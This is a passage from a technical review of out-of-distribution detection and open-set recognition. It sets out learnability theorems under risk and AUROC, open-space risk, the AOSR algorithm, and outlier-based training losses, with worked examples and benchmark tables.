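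The best available α-risk need not be straight. Each rule in the collection $\mathcal{H}$ has its own line, and the best α-risk at each α is the height of the lowest line there. In the interval example it rises from 0 to 0.25 at α = 0.5 and falls back to 0, because the best rule changes in the middle. If an algorithm learns the task, its straight lines get arbitrarily close to this curve at every α as the sample grows. Straight lines can only converge to a straight line, so the curve must be straight too. Its ends are the best ID risk (at α = 0) and the best OOD risk (at α = 1), which gives the linear condition:

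$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in [0,1)$$

In the interval example, the right side of the condition is always 0, because one rule accepts every ID input and another rejects every OOD input. The left side is 0.1 when α is 0.2, so the condition fails.

The 2022 paper illustrates the argument by training the energy method on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 artificial examples. When the ID and OOD data overlapped, the best α-risk was a bent line, which the method's straight lines could not match at any of the three sizes. When a gap separated the data, the best α-risk was a straight line, which the method could approach.

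For a single pair of ID and OOD distributions, the linear condition is also sufficient (Theorem 2). If it holds, then for any positive margin, some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ comes within that margin of both the best ID risk and the best OOD risk. An algorithm can then output, for a sample of size $n$, a rule that is within $2/n$ of the best on both. It can ignore the examples, because its designer can choose the rules for that one pair in advance. Learning a single pair is therefore a very weak requirement, yet overlap can make even this impossible.

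Although a clinic has only one unknown share, an algorithm must do well at every α if the developer doesn't know the true one. The algorithm receives the same training data at every α, so it can't adapt to the true share. Theorem 1 covers this case for what Fang and colleagues call a prior-unknown space, in which the distributions under consideration include each pair at every unknown share below 1. If the developer knows α, the learning problem is different, and the algorithm needn't do well at other shares.

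### All distributions

Fang and colleagues call the ID and OOD distributions overlapping if both have positive density on some set of inputs of positive size. They prove that the linear condition fails for overlapping distributions if $\mathcal{H}$ contains rules with ID risk arbitrarily close to 0 and rules, possibly different ones, with OOD risk arbitrarily close to 0.

The proof uses a part of the overlap where both densities are above some fixed level. Any rule either assigns an input there a known label, which is wrong if the input is OOD, or rejects it, which is wrong if the input is ID. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, both mistakes have positive weight. Every rule therefore has an α-risk above some positive minimum, but the linear condition would require the best α-risk to be 0.

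By Theorem 4, which follows almost at once, the task is not learnable over all distributions if two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree about whether to reject some input. Suppose that one rule labels a picture "eczema" and another rejects it. Let every ID input be this picture, with the label "eczema", and let every OOD input be the same picture. The first rule then has an ID risk of 0 and the second an OOD risk of 0, but the two distributions overlap completely. Whatever the value of α, the training sample is $n$ copies of the same labelled picture.

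This proof has little bearing on detectors in use, because no one would expect a detector to tell two identical pictures apart. Theorem 4 rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, as the guarantees of ordinary PAC learning do. The interval example is more worrying in practice, because the algorithm can't approach the best α-risk even though half of each distribution is easy to classify.

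### Known and unknown inputs that never coincide

If overlap were the only obstacle, one could simply restrict the theory to pairs without it. A clear photograph of a raccoon is never a photograph of a dog, after all. Fang and colleagues therefore consider all pairs in which the ID and OOD inputs have no values in common (the supports are disjoint). By Theorem 5, learning still fails if $\mathcal{H}$ has three properties:

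- For every input, at least one rule in $\mathcal{H}$ answers "unknown".
- The rules have finite VC dimension when one considers only whether they accept or reject.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept.

The first property is easy to satisfy because $\mathcal{H}$ only needs to contain one rule that rejects everything. The second is surprising because finite VC dimension is what makes ordinary classification learnable. Here, it means that $\mathcal{H}$ cannot produce every pattern of acceptances and rejections, and some pairs of distributions may need a missing pattern.

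Two small collections of rules, also made up, show what can go wrong. In one, every rule accepts the numbers above some threshold. Let all ID inputs be the number 1 and all OOD inputs the number 2. Any rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that accepts 1 also accepts 2, so the only sensible options are to accept both, with an α-risk of α, or to reject both, with an α-risk of 1 − α. The right choice depends on α, as in the interval example. A detector with a fixed score has the same problem when unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones.

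In the other collection, every rule rejects exactly one number. Suppose all ID inputs are 0, and the OOD inputs are either all 1 or all 2. In each case, the rule that rejects the OOD number is perfect. But the training data consist of zeros in both cases, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. If it rejects 1 with probability $t$, its average OOD risk is $1-t$ when the OOD inputs are 1, and at least $t$ when they are 2. The worse of the two is at least 0.5. This failure occurs because the training data contain no information about where the OOD inputs are, and it does not depend on α.

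The general proof combines the two failures. Let $v$ be the VC dimension, and take $v+2$ inputs that some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ accepts. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many patterns of acceptance and rejection the rules can produce on these inputs. With a VC dimension of 1 and three inputs, for example, they produce at most four of the eight patterns. So at least one mixed pattern, with at least one acceptance and one rejection, cannot be produced by any rule. Let the ID inputs be those marked as accepted in this pattern and the OOD inputs be those marked as rejected.

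Some rule accepts all of these inputs, so the best ID risk is 0 when the true labels are the ones that rule assigns. If another rule rejects all of the OOD inputs, the best OOD risk is also 0. No single rule achieves both, so the linear condition fails, as it did with the thresholds. If no rule rejects all of the OOD inputs, each of them still has a rule that rejects it. The algorithm would then need a rule that does well on every possible OOD input separately. Such a rule would also do well on all of them together, which no rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can do.

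There are finitely many digital images, so the third property strictly fails for them, but the proof needs only $v+2$ inputs that one rule accepts. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. At 32 bits each, they can take at most $2^{352{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, so the VC dimension $v$ is at most 352 million. The number of possible images of CIFAR-10's size is far larger, with about 7,400 digits. If the network has an "unknown" output, setting a constant in its last layer can make it accept or reject every image, so the conditions of the proof hold. The same is true of a network a thousand times larger.

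Removing the limit on $\mathcal{H}$ causes a different problem. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible rule, and there are two million possible inputs, half of them ID and half OOD, with any division allowed. A sample of 1,000 training examples shows that those inputs are ID but gives no evidence about the rest. At α = 0.5, the algorithm's α-risk, averaged over all divisions, is still about 0.5, while the best possible is 0. A sample of many millions would be enough here, but a larger set of possible inputs would require a larger sample, so if the inputs are unlimited, no single sample size works for all divisions.

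### Neural networks and several known classes

Theorem 18 applies the overlap argument to neural networks. It covers fully connected networks that have an output for "unknown", and networks that reject inputs by thresholding MSP, a temperature-scaled version of it, or the energy score. If there is one known class and any allowed pair of distributions overlaps, the task is not learnable under risk. The theorem needs no separate assumption about the best ID and OOD risks, because such a network can bring the ID risk to 0 by accepting everything or the OOD risk to 0 by rejecting everything.

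When there are several known classes, they may overlap, so the best ID risk can be above 0. Fang and colleagues conjecture that the task is then learnable in some special cases even though ID and OOD inputs overlap. But overlap among the known classes isn't enough to make it learnable. If every mistake costs 1 and $\mathcal{H}$ contains all rules, guessing the label of an ambiguous ID input is always better than rejecting it, while OOD inputs should still be rejected, so minimizing the two risks still requires different rules.

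A lower loss for rejecting known inputs can remove this conflict. In the two-interval example, suppose that ID inputs below 0.5 belong to class A, those between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely to belong to A or B, and rejecting a known input incurs a loss of 0.3 instead of 1. In the overlap, guessing the class of an ID input incurs an average loss of 0.5, so rejection is better for ID inputs as well as OOD ones. The rule "A below 0.5, otherwise unknown" is therefore best at every α, and its α-risk, $0.15(1-\alpha)$, is linear in α. A simple network can implement this rule, so the conjecture is correct for this pair of distributions. The conflict disappears because Chow's rule would reject the whole overlap even if there were no unknowns.

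It is unclear how often real data overlap in the theorem's sense. Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-OOD tasks may overlap, and call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. For example, a photograph of a rash might not show whether it is eczema or the early stage of a rare condition. But two classes can also look very similar without producing any of the same images. A sharp photograph of a wolf, for instance, probably could not also be a photograph of a dog.

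### Replacing risk with AUROC

The α-risk requires a decision about each input, and AUROC only requires an order. In the interval example this makes the task learnable. One optimal score is $s(x) = -x$, which treats smaller numbers as more familiar. An ID input below 0.5 always scores above an OOD input. An ID input in the overlap scores above the half of the OOD inputs that lie beyond 1, and it is equally likely to score above or below an OOD input in the overlap. The AUROC is

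$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.875$$

No score can do better, because ID and OOD inputs are equally common throughout the overlap. This calculation does not depend on α, so the same score is optimal for every α. An algorithm that always returns $-x$ learns this pair perfectly under AUROC, although no algorithm can learn it under risk.

This is a weaker result than it seems, because any single pair is learnable under AUROC. An algorithm can return a nearly optimal score that its designer chose in advance for that pair. To use the score, the developer still has to set the threshold at 0.5 or at 1, and the right choice again depends on α.

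Under AUROC, learning becomes difficult when the OOD distribution can vary. Suppose OOD inputs are uniform on either [0.5, 1.5], as before, or [−0.5, 0.5]. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for each case and for an equal mixture of the two.

| Score | OOD on [0.5, 1.5] | OOD on [−0.5, 0.5] | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-x$ | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| $x$ | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1 inside [0, 1], 0 outside | 75% | 75% | 75% |
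| Best possible | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75% |

In the mixture, half of the OOD inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], just like the ID inputs, so no score can separate that half from the ID inputs. The best AUROC on the mixture is therefore 75%. The AUROC of any score on the mixture is the average of its AUROCs on the two separate cases, so no score can average more than 75% over the two. But the best possible AUROC in each case alone is 87.5%. Any algorithm must therefore fall at least 12.5 percentage points short of the best in at least one case, however many ID examples it has.

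Fang and colleagues generalise this with a linear condition for AUROC. Let $O_1$ and $O_2$ be two OOD distributions that can occur with the same ID distribution $I$, and let $\beta$ be the weight of $O_1$ in a mixture of the two. (The paper writes α for this weight, but it isn't the unknown share.) For every β from 0 up to 1, the condition requires that

$$\sup_{r}\,\text{AUROC}(r; I, \beta O_1 + (1-\beta)O_2) = \beta \sup_{r}\,\text{AUROC}(r; I, O_1) + (1-\beta)\sup_{r}\,\text{AUROC}(r; I, O_2)$$

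where $r$ ranges over the available scores. Theorem 3 shows that this is necessary for learnability. An algorithm that learns both cases must, with enough data, return scores that are nearly optimal for each, and these scores reach nearly the average of the two best values on the mixture. No score can exceed that average, so it must be the best value for the mixture. In the interval example the average is 87.5% and the best value for the mixture is 75%.

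A lemma gives a general case in which the condition fails. It requires two OOD distributions, each overlapping a share of the ID inputs that the other does not. For each distribution, some available score must also reach the best possible AUROC. Fang and colleagues comment that a single overlapping pair is enough under proper conditions. The lemma needs two pairs because a single pair can overlap and still be learnable, as the pair of intervals shows.

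### AUROC without restrictions, without overlap and with networks

By Theorem 6, the counterpart of Theorem 4, the task is not learnable under AUROC over all distributions if two available scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. The proof uses only these two inputs. Each makes up half of the ID data, and the OOD data consist entirely of one or the other. Ranking the OOD input lower gives an AUROC of 75%, and ranking it higher gives 25%. An algorithm can't tell from the training data which input will be OOD, so in one of the cases it must fall at least 25 percentage points short of 75%.

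Theorem 7 excludes overlap, as Theorem 5 does for risk. For every input, some available score must rank that input below all others. The comparisons between pairs of inputs must have a finite VC dimension $d$, and there must be at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs. With $d = 10$ and natural logarithms, that is about 1,470 inputs, fewer than the 2,048 possible 11-pixel black-and-white images.

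The proof again uses counting. There are $2^m - 2$ ways to divide $m$ inputs into a nonempty ID group and a nonempty OOD group. A score that orders the inputs can perfectly separate at most $m-1$ of these divisions, one for each place to cut the order. Because the VC dimension is finite, the number of different orders grows only as a power of $m$, so for large $m$ there is some division that no score separates perfectly. If the OOD data were just one input from that division's OOD group, some score would rank that input lowest and reach 100%. By the linear condition, some score should then reach 100% on the whole group too, which is a contradiction.

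Theorem 19 applies to networks and is narrower than Theorem 18. It shows that the task is not learnable under AUROC when the following conditions hold. The scores must come from a fully connected network, either directly or through MSP, temperature-scaled MSP or energy, and for every input, some score function must rank that input lowest. The ID distribution must be discrete, and the OOD data must be able to consist entirely of one ID input or entirely of another.

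The unavoidable loss in this last example can be tiny. If there are 1,000 equally common ID inputs, an algorithm that ranks the two suspicious inputs at the bottom and ties them has an AUROC only 0.05 percentage points below the best possible in either case. The task is still unlearnable, because the definition requires the shortfall to vanish, but no user would notice it. In the two-interval example, the loss is 12.5 points. Whether an impossibility theorem matters in an application therefore depends on the size of the loss, which the theorems don't specify.

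### Whether AUROC is the stricter criterion

Fang and colleagues also remark that AUROC is stricter than risk, on the ground that perfect classification does not imply a perfect AUROC. This is not true if both criteria judge the same decisions about what to reject. Suppose a rule rejects a share $a$ of ID inputs and accepts a share $b$ of OOD inputs. Use its decision as a score, with 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for rejected ones. Counting ties as one half, the AUROC is

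$$(1-a)(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-a)b + a(1-b)\big] = 1 - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, the AUROC is 80%. A rule that makes no mistakes has $a = b = 0$ and an AUROC of 100%. A detector that thresholds a finer score also has an AUROC of 100% if it makes no mistakes, because every ID input then scores above the threshold and every OOD input scores at or below it.

The remark can be true if the classifier and the score are separate. A network might have a perfect "unknown" output while a researcher computes the AUROC from its MSP, which need not agree with that output. The remark is also true if "classification" means choosing only among the known classes. AUROC is less strict in one respect, though, because it ignores confusion between known classes.

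For learnability, neither criterion is always harder. A single pair of overlapping intervals is learnable under AUROC and not under risk. The opposite can happen too. Let ID inputs be uniform on [0, 1], with two known classes equally likely at every point, and let rejecting a known input cost 0.3 and a wrong label cost 1. Rejecting everything gives an ID risk of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and an OOD risk of 0. It is therefore the best rule for every α and every OOD distribution, and an algorithm that always returns it learns the task under risk. If the OOD inputs may lie on either [0.5, 1.5] or [−0.5, 0.5], the same task is not learnable under AUROC, for the reason given earlier. (The learnable system is of no use to anyone, because it rejects every input. Learnability concerns the distance to the best available value, not whether that value is good.)

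Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues call the linear condition for AUROC the weaker of the two necessary conditions, and their results for AUROC are correspondingly less complete. Calling it weaker fits the examples better than the remark about strictness does. Under risk, an algorithm has to work without knowledge of α or the OOD distribution, while AUROC does not depend on α.

### Related claims about risk and training loss

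Other papers describe parts of the same difficulty without claiming that learning is impossible. For example, *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a 2018 survey, observes that open-space risk is often hard to analyse quantitatively because unknown classes are absent from training.

*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) slightly perturbs a network's parameters and measures how uncertain the predictions are, but this may not work for unknown inputs that closely resemble known classes. The paper attributes such failures to overlapping class distributions, and supports this with a plot in which known and unknown inputs have overlapping uncertainties. The plot is limited evidence for that explanation, because the network may not have learned the features that distinguish the two groups, as with the cats and dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues. To handle difficult inputs, the paper adds a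 further detection stage.

*Beyond the Simplex* (2026) analyses the training loss instead of the criterion. The loss pulls the features of each known class towards a prototype, a fixed point for that class, and pushes the features of auxiliary background images away. One part of the loss is small when known features lie close to their prototypes. If this part is at most $\delta^2$, and the closest two prototypes are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the average unfamiliarity score of the known training examples is at most $2\delta/\Delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 2$, the bound is 0.1. Together with a bound for the background images, this can guarantee that the scores of the two training groups are separate. But according to the paper, this separation does not by itself guarantee that future unknown classes will be rejected.

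## Replacing the missing unknowns: open-space risk, auxiliary data and training losses

Examples of known classes carry no information about the OOD risk, so every method that rejects unknown inputs has to assume something about them. Some methods assume that unknown inputs lie far from the training data, some generate artificial unknowns, and some train on real images collected from elsewhere. Each assumption lets developers compute an OOD risk for the assumed unknowns, but these may be quite different from the real ones.

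### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues' definition of OSR from 2013 relies on distance. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system accepts $x$ as known and 0 if it rejects it. Let $O$ be the open space, the region far from all training data, and let $S$ be a large ball that contains both the training data and the open space under consideration. The open-space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space:

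$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

To reduce open-space risk for support vector machines, Scheirer and colleagues added a second plane parallel to the decision plane, so that the machine accepts only points in the slab between the two.

Dividing the numerator by the volume of $O$ instead gives the share of open space that the system accepts. This share equals the OOD risk, with a loss of 1 per mistake, if unknown inputs are spread evenly over the open space. Both quantities increase as the system accepts more open space, but they can differ a lot in size. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the training data fill the interval from 0 to 1, and everything else counts as open space.

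| Range of possible inputs | Accepted inputs | Open-space risk | OOD risk with evenly spread unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 0 and above | 0.80 | 0.444 |
| −5 to 5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 and above | 0.98 | 0.495 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.005 |

The table also shows the difficulty with unbounded space. No probability distribution is uniform over an infinite line. As the range grows, the OOD risk of any bounded region shrinks towards zero, so it barely distinguishes a tight boundary from a loose one. The open-space risk still distinguishes them, at 0.33 for the region from 0 to 1.5 and 0.67 for the region from 0 to 3. For an unbounded region, however, it depends on the size of the ball, which the developer chooses.

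Whether inputs are spread evenly also depends on the scale used to measure them. If unknown inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 100, a system that accepts the numbers from 1 to 10 accepts 9% of them. If their logarithms are spread evenly instead, it accepts 50%.

Digital images avoid the problem of infinite space because every pixel has a minimum and maximum value. But an image drawn uniformly from all possible images is noise, and a photograph of a rare rash looks far more like eczema than like noise. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that the density of known inputs, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal classifier trained to tell known inputs from uniform noise. The classifier's output, $p_{\text{in}}(x)/(p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda)$ for some positive constant $\lambda$, increases with $p_{\text{in}}(x)$.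 They argue that learning to tell photographs from noise teaches a system little about photographs of other classes.

A developer can measure open space in a network's features instead of in pixels, but unknown classes need not lie in the open part of that space either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, the features of cats and dogs overlapped.

### An auxiliary domain of invented unknowns

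Fang and colleagues' 2021 paper on open-set learning replaces the real unknown inputs with artificial ones that a developer can sample. The resulting mixture, called an auxiliary domain, has the same known inputs as the real mixture and the same correct label for every input. It must also cover every place where real inputs can occur.

The learner has $n$ known examples and $m$ artificial points from a distribution $U$, such as a uniform one. For each artificial point it estimates $r$, the density of known inputs there divided by the density of $U$. It treats points with a very low $r$ as unknown. From all this it computes an estimated risk $\hat{R}(h)$ for each rule $h$. Writing $P_u$ for the distribution of real unknowns and $Q_u$ for that of the artificial ones, the error of the estimate has the bound

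$$\big|(1-\alpha)\hat{R}(h) - R^{\alpha}(h)\big| \;\le\; c\Big(\max\{1,\tfrac{\beta}{\tau}\}+\beta\Big)\,O_p(\sqrt{\lambda}) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,c\,\beta\,U(0<r\le 2\tau) \;+\; \alpha\, d_h(P_u,Q_u) \;+\; \alpha\Lambda$$

- The term with $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is the error from having finitely many examples. Here $c$ is the largest possible loss, $\beta$ is the weight given to artificial unknowns, and $\lambda$ is a constant in the estimate of $r$ that can shrink almost as fast as $1/n$. The term therefore shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided there are at least as many artificial points as examples.
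- $U(0<r\le 2\tau)$ is the share of artificial points where known inputs occur but are rare. The learner may wrongly treat these points as unknown. A lower threshold $\tau$ makes this term smaller but increases $\beta/\tau$ in the estimation error, so the learner then needs more examples.
- $d_h(P_u,Q_u)$ measures how much the real and artificial unknowns differ. It compares how often $h$ disagrees with another rule on each kind of unknown, and takes the largest difference over all rules in $\mathcal{H}$.
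- $\Lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single rule can make on both kinds of unknown. It is zero if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a rule that rejects everything.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, and a rule accepts 10% of the artificial unknowns but 60% of the real ones. A rule that rejects everything disagrees with it on 10% of the artificial unknowns and 60% of the real ones, so $d_h$ is at least 0.5 and adds at least 0.1 to the bound. The true gap between the two α-risks is also 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A developer cannot compute $d_h$ because it depends on the real unknowns, and collecting more known examples does not reduce it.

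### How the guarantee avoids the later impossibility theorems

To remove the last two terms, Fang and colleagues assume that some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ perfectly separates known from unknown inputs over the whole input space. They also assume that any other rule can be combined with this one to reject whatever the perfect rule rejects and label everything else as the other rule does. The best rules then make no mistakes on unknown inputs, wherever they lie, so any rule that is best for the artificial unknowns is also best for the real ones.

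This is exactly true only for the best rule. Suppose known inputs lie between 0 and 1, artificial unknowns are spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 2, and the real unknowns lie between 1.2 and 1.4. A rule that wrongly accepts inputs from 1.2 to 1.25 accepts 2.5% of the artificial unknowns but 25% of the real ones. The location of the real unknowns can therefore affect how close the learner must get to the best rule, and so how many examples it needs.

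Under these assumptions, the 2021 paper proves that open-set learning is possible. Its guarantee is only "almost" PAC because the paper uses a looser definition of learning, in which the sample size can depend on the distribution and the learner's α-risk can exceed the best α-risk by a small margin. The margin is needed because, for fixed $\tau$, $U(0<r\le 2\tau)$ does not vanish as the sample grows. No single $\tau$ makes this term small for every distribution, since known inputs can be rare over an arbitrarily large region, so the guarantee also needs some limit on such regions.

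The guarantee is compatible with the later impossibility theorems because it assumes perfect separation. This assumption excludes overlap, since no rule can separate eczema from a rare condition if the same picture can show either. Without overlap, learning can still fail when no rule in $\mathcal{H}$ fits some pair of distributions, and the assumption excludes those pairs too. In the earlier example, where every rule rejects exactly one number and all known inputs are 0, no rule rejects everything except 0. The 2021 theorem therefore applies only when a rule in $\mathcal{H}$ exactly matches the boundary of the known classes, and known examples alone cannot confirm that no unknown input falls inside that boundary.

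### The AOSR algorithm

Fang and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called auxiliary open-set risk (AOSR), which has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes and use the output of its second-to-last layer as the features of each image.
2. Draw artificial points uniformly from the feature space, three for every training example.
3. Score each artificial point between 0 and 1 with an isolation forest, a method that finds points which a few random splits can separate from the rest. A score near 1 means that the point resembles the known data. By default, the algorithm selects 10% of the points as unknown.
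4. Set up a new network with $K+1$ outputs, one of them for "unknown".
5. Train it to label the known examples correctly and the selected artificial points as unknown.

In the last step, an artificial point with score $w$ has the weight $w+\beta$ if $w$ is at most $\tau$. Above $\tau$, the weight falls linearly to zero at $2\tau$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a point with a score of 0.02 has a weight of 0.07, and a point with a score of 0.2 or more has a weight of zero. The algorithm also lowers the overall weight of the artificial points if the network starts to reject many known examples. With 1,000 training examples, this overall weight is about 5 when the network rejects 10 of them and about 0.5 when it rejects 100.

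On artificial data with two crescent-shaped classes, accuracy approached 100% at about 15,000 examples, and the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The unknowns in this test were uniform, like those the algorithm generates, so the test is weak evidence about other unknowns. On real data, the comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the known classes and the unknown class. With MNIST digits as the known classes, AOSR scored 0.953 against pure noise, while CGDL, a method based on a generative model, scored 0.859. Against handwritten characters from Omniglot, AOSR scored 0.825 and CGDL 0.850. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, AOSR was better on images from LSUN and worse on images from ImageNet. When the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones, AOSR did best on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with 0.842 against 0.776 for CGDL on SVHN.

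Removing the artificial points lowered the average score on the MNIST tests from 0.910 to 0.677. The theorems assume a different estimate of $r$, which takes too long to compute on large datasets. With that estimate, the average was 0.855 rather than 0.910.

### Training on collected outliers

Artificial points in a feature space may not resemble anything a camera would produce. The alternative is to collect real images of other things and train the network to be unsure about them. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, call such images "known unknowns", as opposed to the unknown inputs that appear only at test time. Their entropic open-set loss treats the two kinds of training image differently:

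$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to the known class } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a collected outlier} \end{cases}$$

For known images, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For an outlier, it is lowest when all known classes have the same probability. Suppose a network with three classes gives an outlier the logits (4, 1, 0). The negative logarithms of the three probabilities are 0.066, 3.066 and 4.066, so the loss is their average, 2.40. Equal logits would give the minimum loss, log 3, or about 1.10.

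The logits (0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4) both reach this minimum, so the loss does not determine how large an outlier's features are. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that unknown characters often produced smaller features than digits did. They proved that, if the last layer adds no constants, features of zero minimise the loss for an outlier, but other features can minimise it too. The objectosphere loss therefore adds a direct penalty on the length of the feature vector $F(x)$:

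$$J_O(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \\[2pt] \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

If the minimum length $\xi$ is 10, a known image with features of length 7 adds $9\lambda$ to the loss, and one with features of length 12 adds nothing. An outlier with features of length 2 adds $4\lambda$.

Dhamija and colleagues illustrated the losses with a small network trained on MNIST digits and tested on Devanagari characters. With ordinary training, the network gave most of these characters a high probability of being some digit. Adding handwritten Latin letters as an extra "background" class moved most of the Devanagari characters into the background region, but many still overlapped with digits. Training on the same letters with the objectosphere loss separated the Devanagari characters from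 the digits more clearly. They see a background class as inherently limited because the network has to place all unknown inputs in one region of the feature space, even those that share features with a known class.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) proposed a general recipe, which adds a loss on collected outliers to whatever loss the model already uses. For classifiers, the usual version is

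$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

This is the entropic open-set loss with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the outliers. The paper reports that what the model learns from the training outliers carries over to new kinds of outlier.

### What these losses estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a network would output if it minimised the Outlier Exposure loss perfectly. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an input is ID, given that every input is either a known example or a training outlier. The ideal outputs are

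$$p_k^*(x) = q(x)\,P(k \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

This follows from how cross-entropy treats conflicting labels. If the same picture is labeled "eczema" nine times and an outlier once, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the average of the ten targets.

The MSP of such a network depends on both whether the input is ID and how clear its class is. A network with an extra output for outliers provides two possible scores. One is $q(x)$, which equals one minus the probability of "unknown". The other is the largest probability of a known class, which equals $q(x)\max_k P(k \mid x,\text{ID})$. The next table compares the scores for two invented pictures and three known classes.

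| | Ambiguous picture | Suspicious picture |
|---|---|---|
| $q(x)$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Largest class probability if ID | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Extra output: largest known-class probability | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Outlier Exposure: MSP | 0.573 | 0.667 |

The suspicious picture is as likely to be an outlier as not, yet Outlier Exposure gives it the higher score. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, and in the same proportion, $q(x)$ is the best score for detecting them. In that case, the largest known-class probability is the chance that the system's label is correct, which researchers need if they want to reject every likely error. Bitterwolf and colleagues also show that fine-tuning a network to have low energy on known images and high energy on outliers amounts to estimating $q(x)$.

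The comparison of these methods used the same type of network and the same outliers, from the photo collection OpenImages. The next table shows the percentage of OOD images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of known images. The averages cover several test sets, including house numbers, classrooms and noise. The other columns show the near-OOD test, in which each CIFAR dataset provides the unknowns for the other.

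| Training and score | CIFAR-10 known, average | CIFAR-100 images as unknowns | CIFAR-100 known, average | CIFAR-10 images as unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Outlier Exposure, MSP | 15.2 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning, energy | 18.6 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| Extra output, $q(x)$ | 18.8 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 93.9 |
| Extra output, largest known class | 16.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 | 84.5 |

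On average, training on outliers helps a great deal, and the methods differ little. But with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as near OOD, every outlier-trained detector in the table accepted more CIFAR-10 images than plain cross-entropy did. The scores that estimate $q(x)$ did worst, accepting close to the 95% expected of random scores. The same network accepted fewer than 0.1% of new OpenImages pictures, so it had learned to recognise images like its training outliers almost perfectly without learning to recognise new classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest known-class probability as the safest choice when the real unknowns may differ from the training outliers, and these results support that.

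### When outliers resemble known classes

Training with outliers closer to the known classes creates a new problem. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) combined five training methods with five scores, including MSP and the maximum logit. The training methods cross-entropy and ARPL used no outliers, while Outlier Exposure, objectosphere and an extra "unknown" output did. The study's main measure is the area under the OSCR curve, which counts a known image as a success only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly.

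The small tests used four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and separate sets of 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as the outliers and unknowns. All three outlier methods beat the methods without outliers, by up to 5.9 percentage points with MSP. Increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 50 added more than 2 points, even though the number of unknown classes also rose.

The large tests used three sets of ImageNet classes, with the known, outlier and unknown classes more alike in each successive set. Outlier Exposure and objectosphere lost their benefit in these tests and mostly did worse than cross-entropy on the two harder sets. The extra output kept its advantage with the same data. Combined with PostMax, a score that takes feature size into account, it gained 8.3 points on the hardest set, while objectosphere lost 1.2.

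van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the failure to "magnitude collapse". Outlier Exposure and objectosphere shrink the features of outliers, and they also shrink the features of known classes that look like the outliers. On the hardest ImageNet set, differences in average feature size explained up to 38% of the variation in how often the system accepted and correctly labelled each known class. To reproduce the effect on a small scale, they trained networks on handwritten digits with outlier characters that resemble 1 and 9. The rate for the digit 1 fell to between 58% and 89%, depending on the combination of loss and score, while digits other than 1 and 9 stayed above 96.7%.

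In the formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues, if a picture is equally common among known images and outliers, the ideal Outlier Exposure output adds the same amount to the probability of every known class. The most likely class stays the same, so a perfectly trained network would lose no accuracy. But the differences between the class probabilities shrink by half, and a real network with small features can more easily get their order wrong. With an extra output, the network can give "unknown" half of the probability, and it still needs large features to give a confident answer when the picture is clear.

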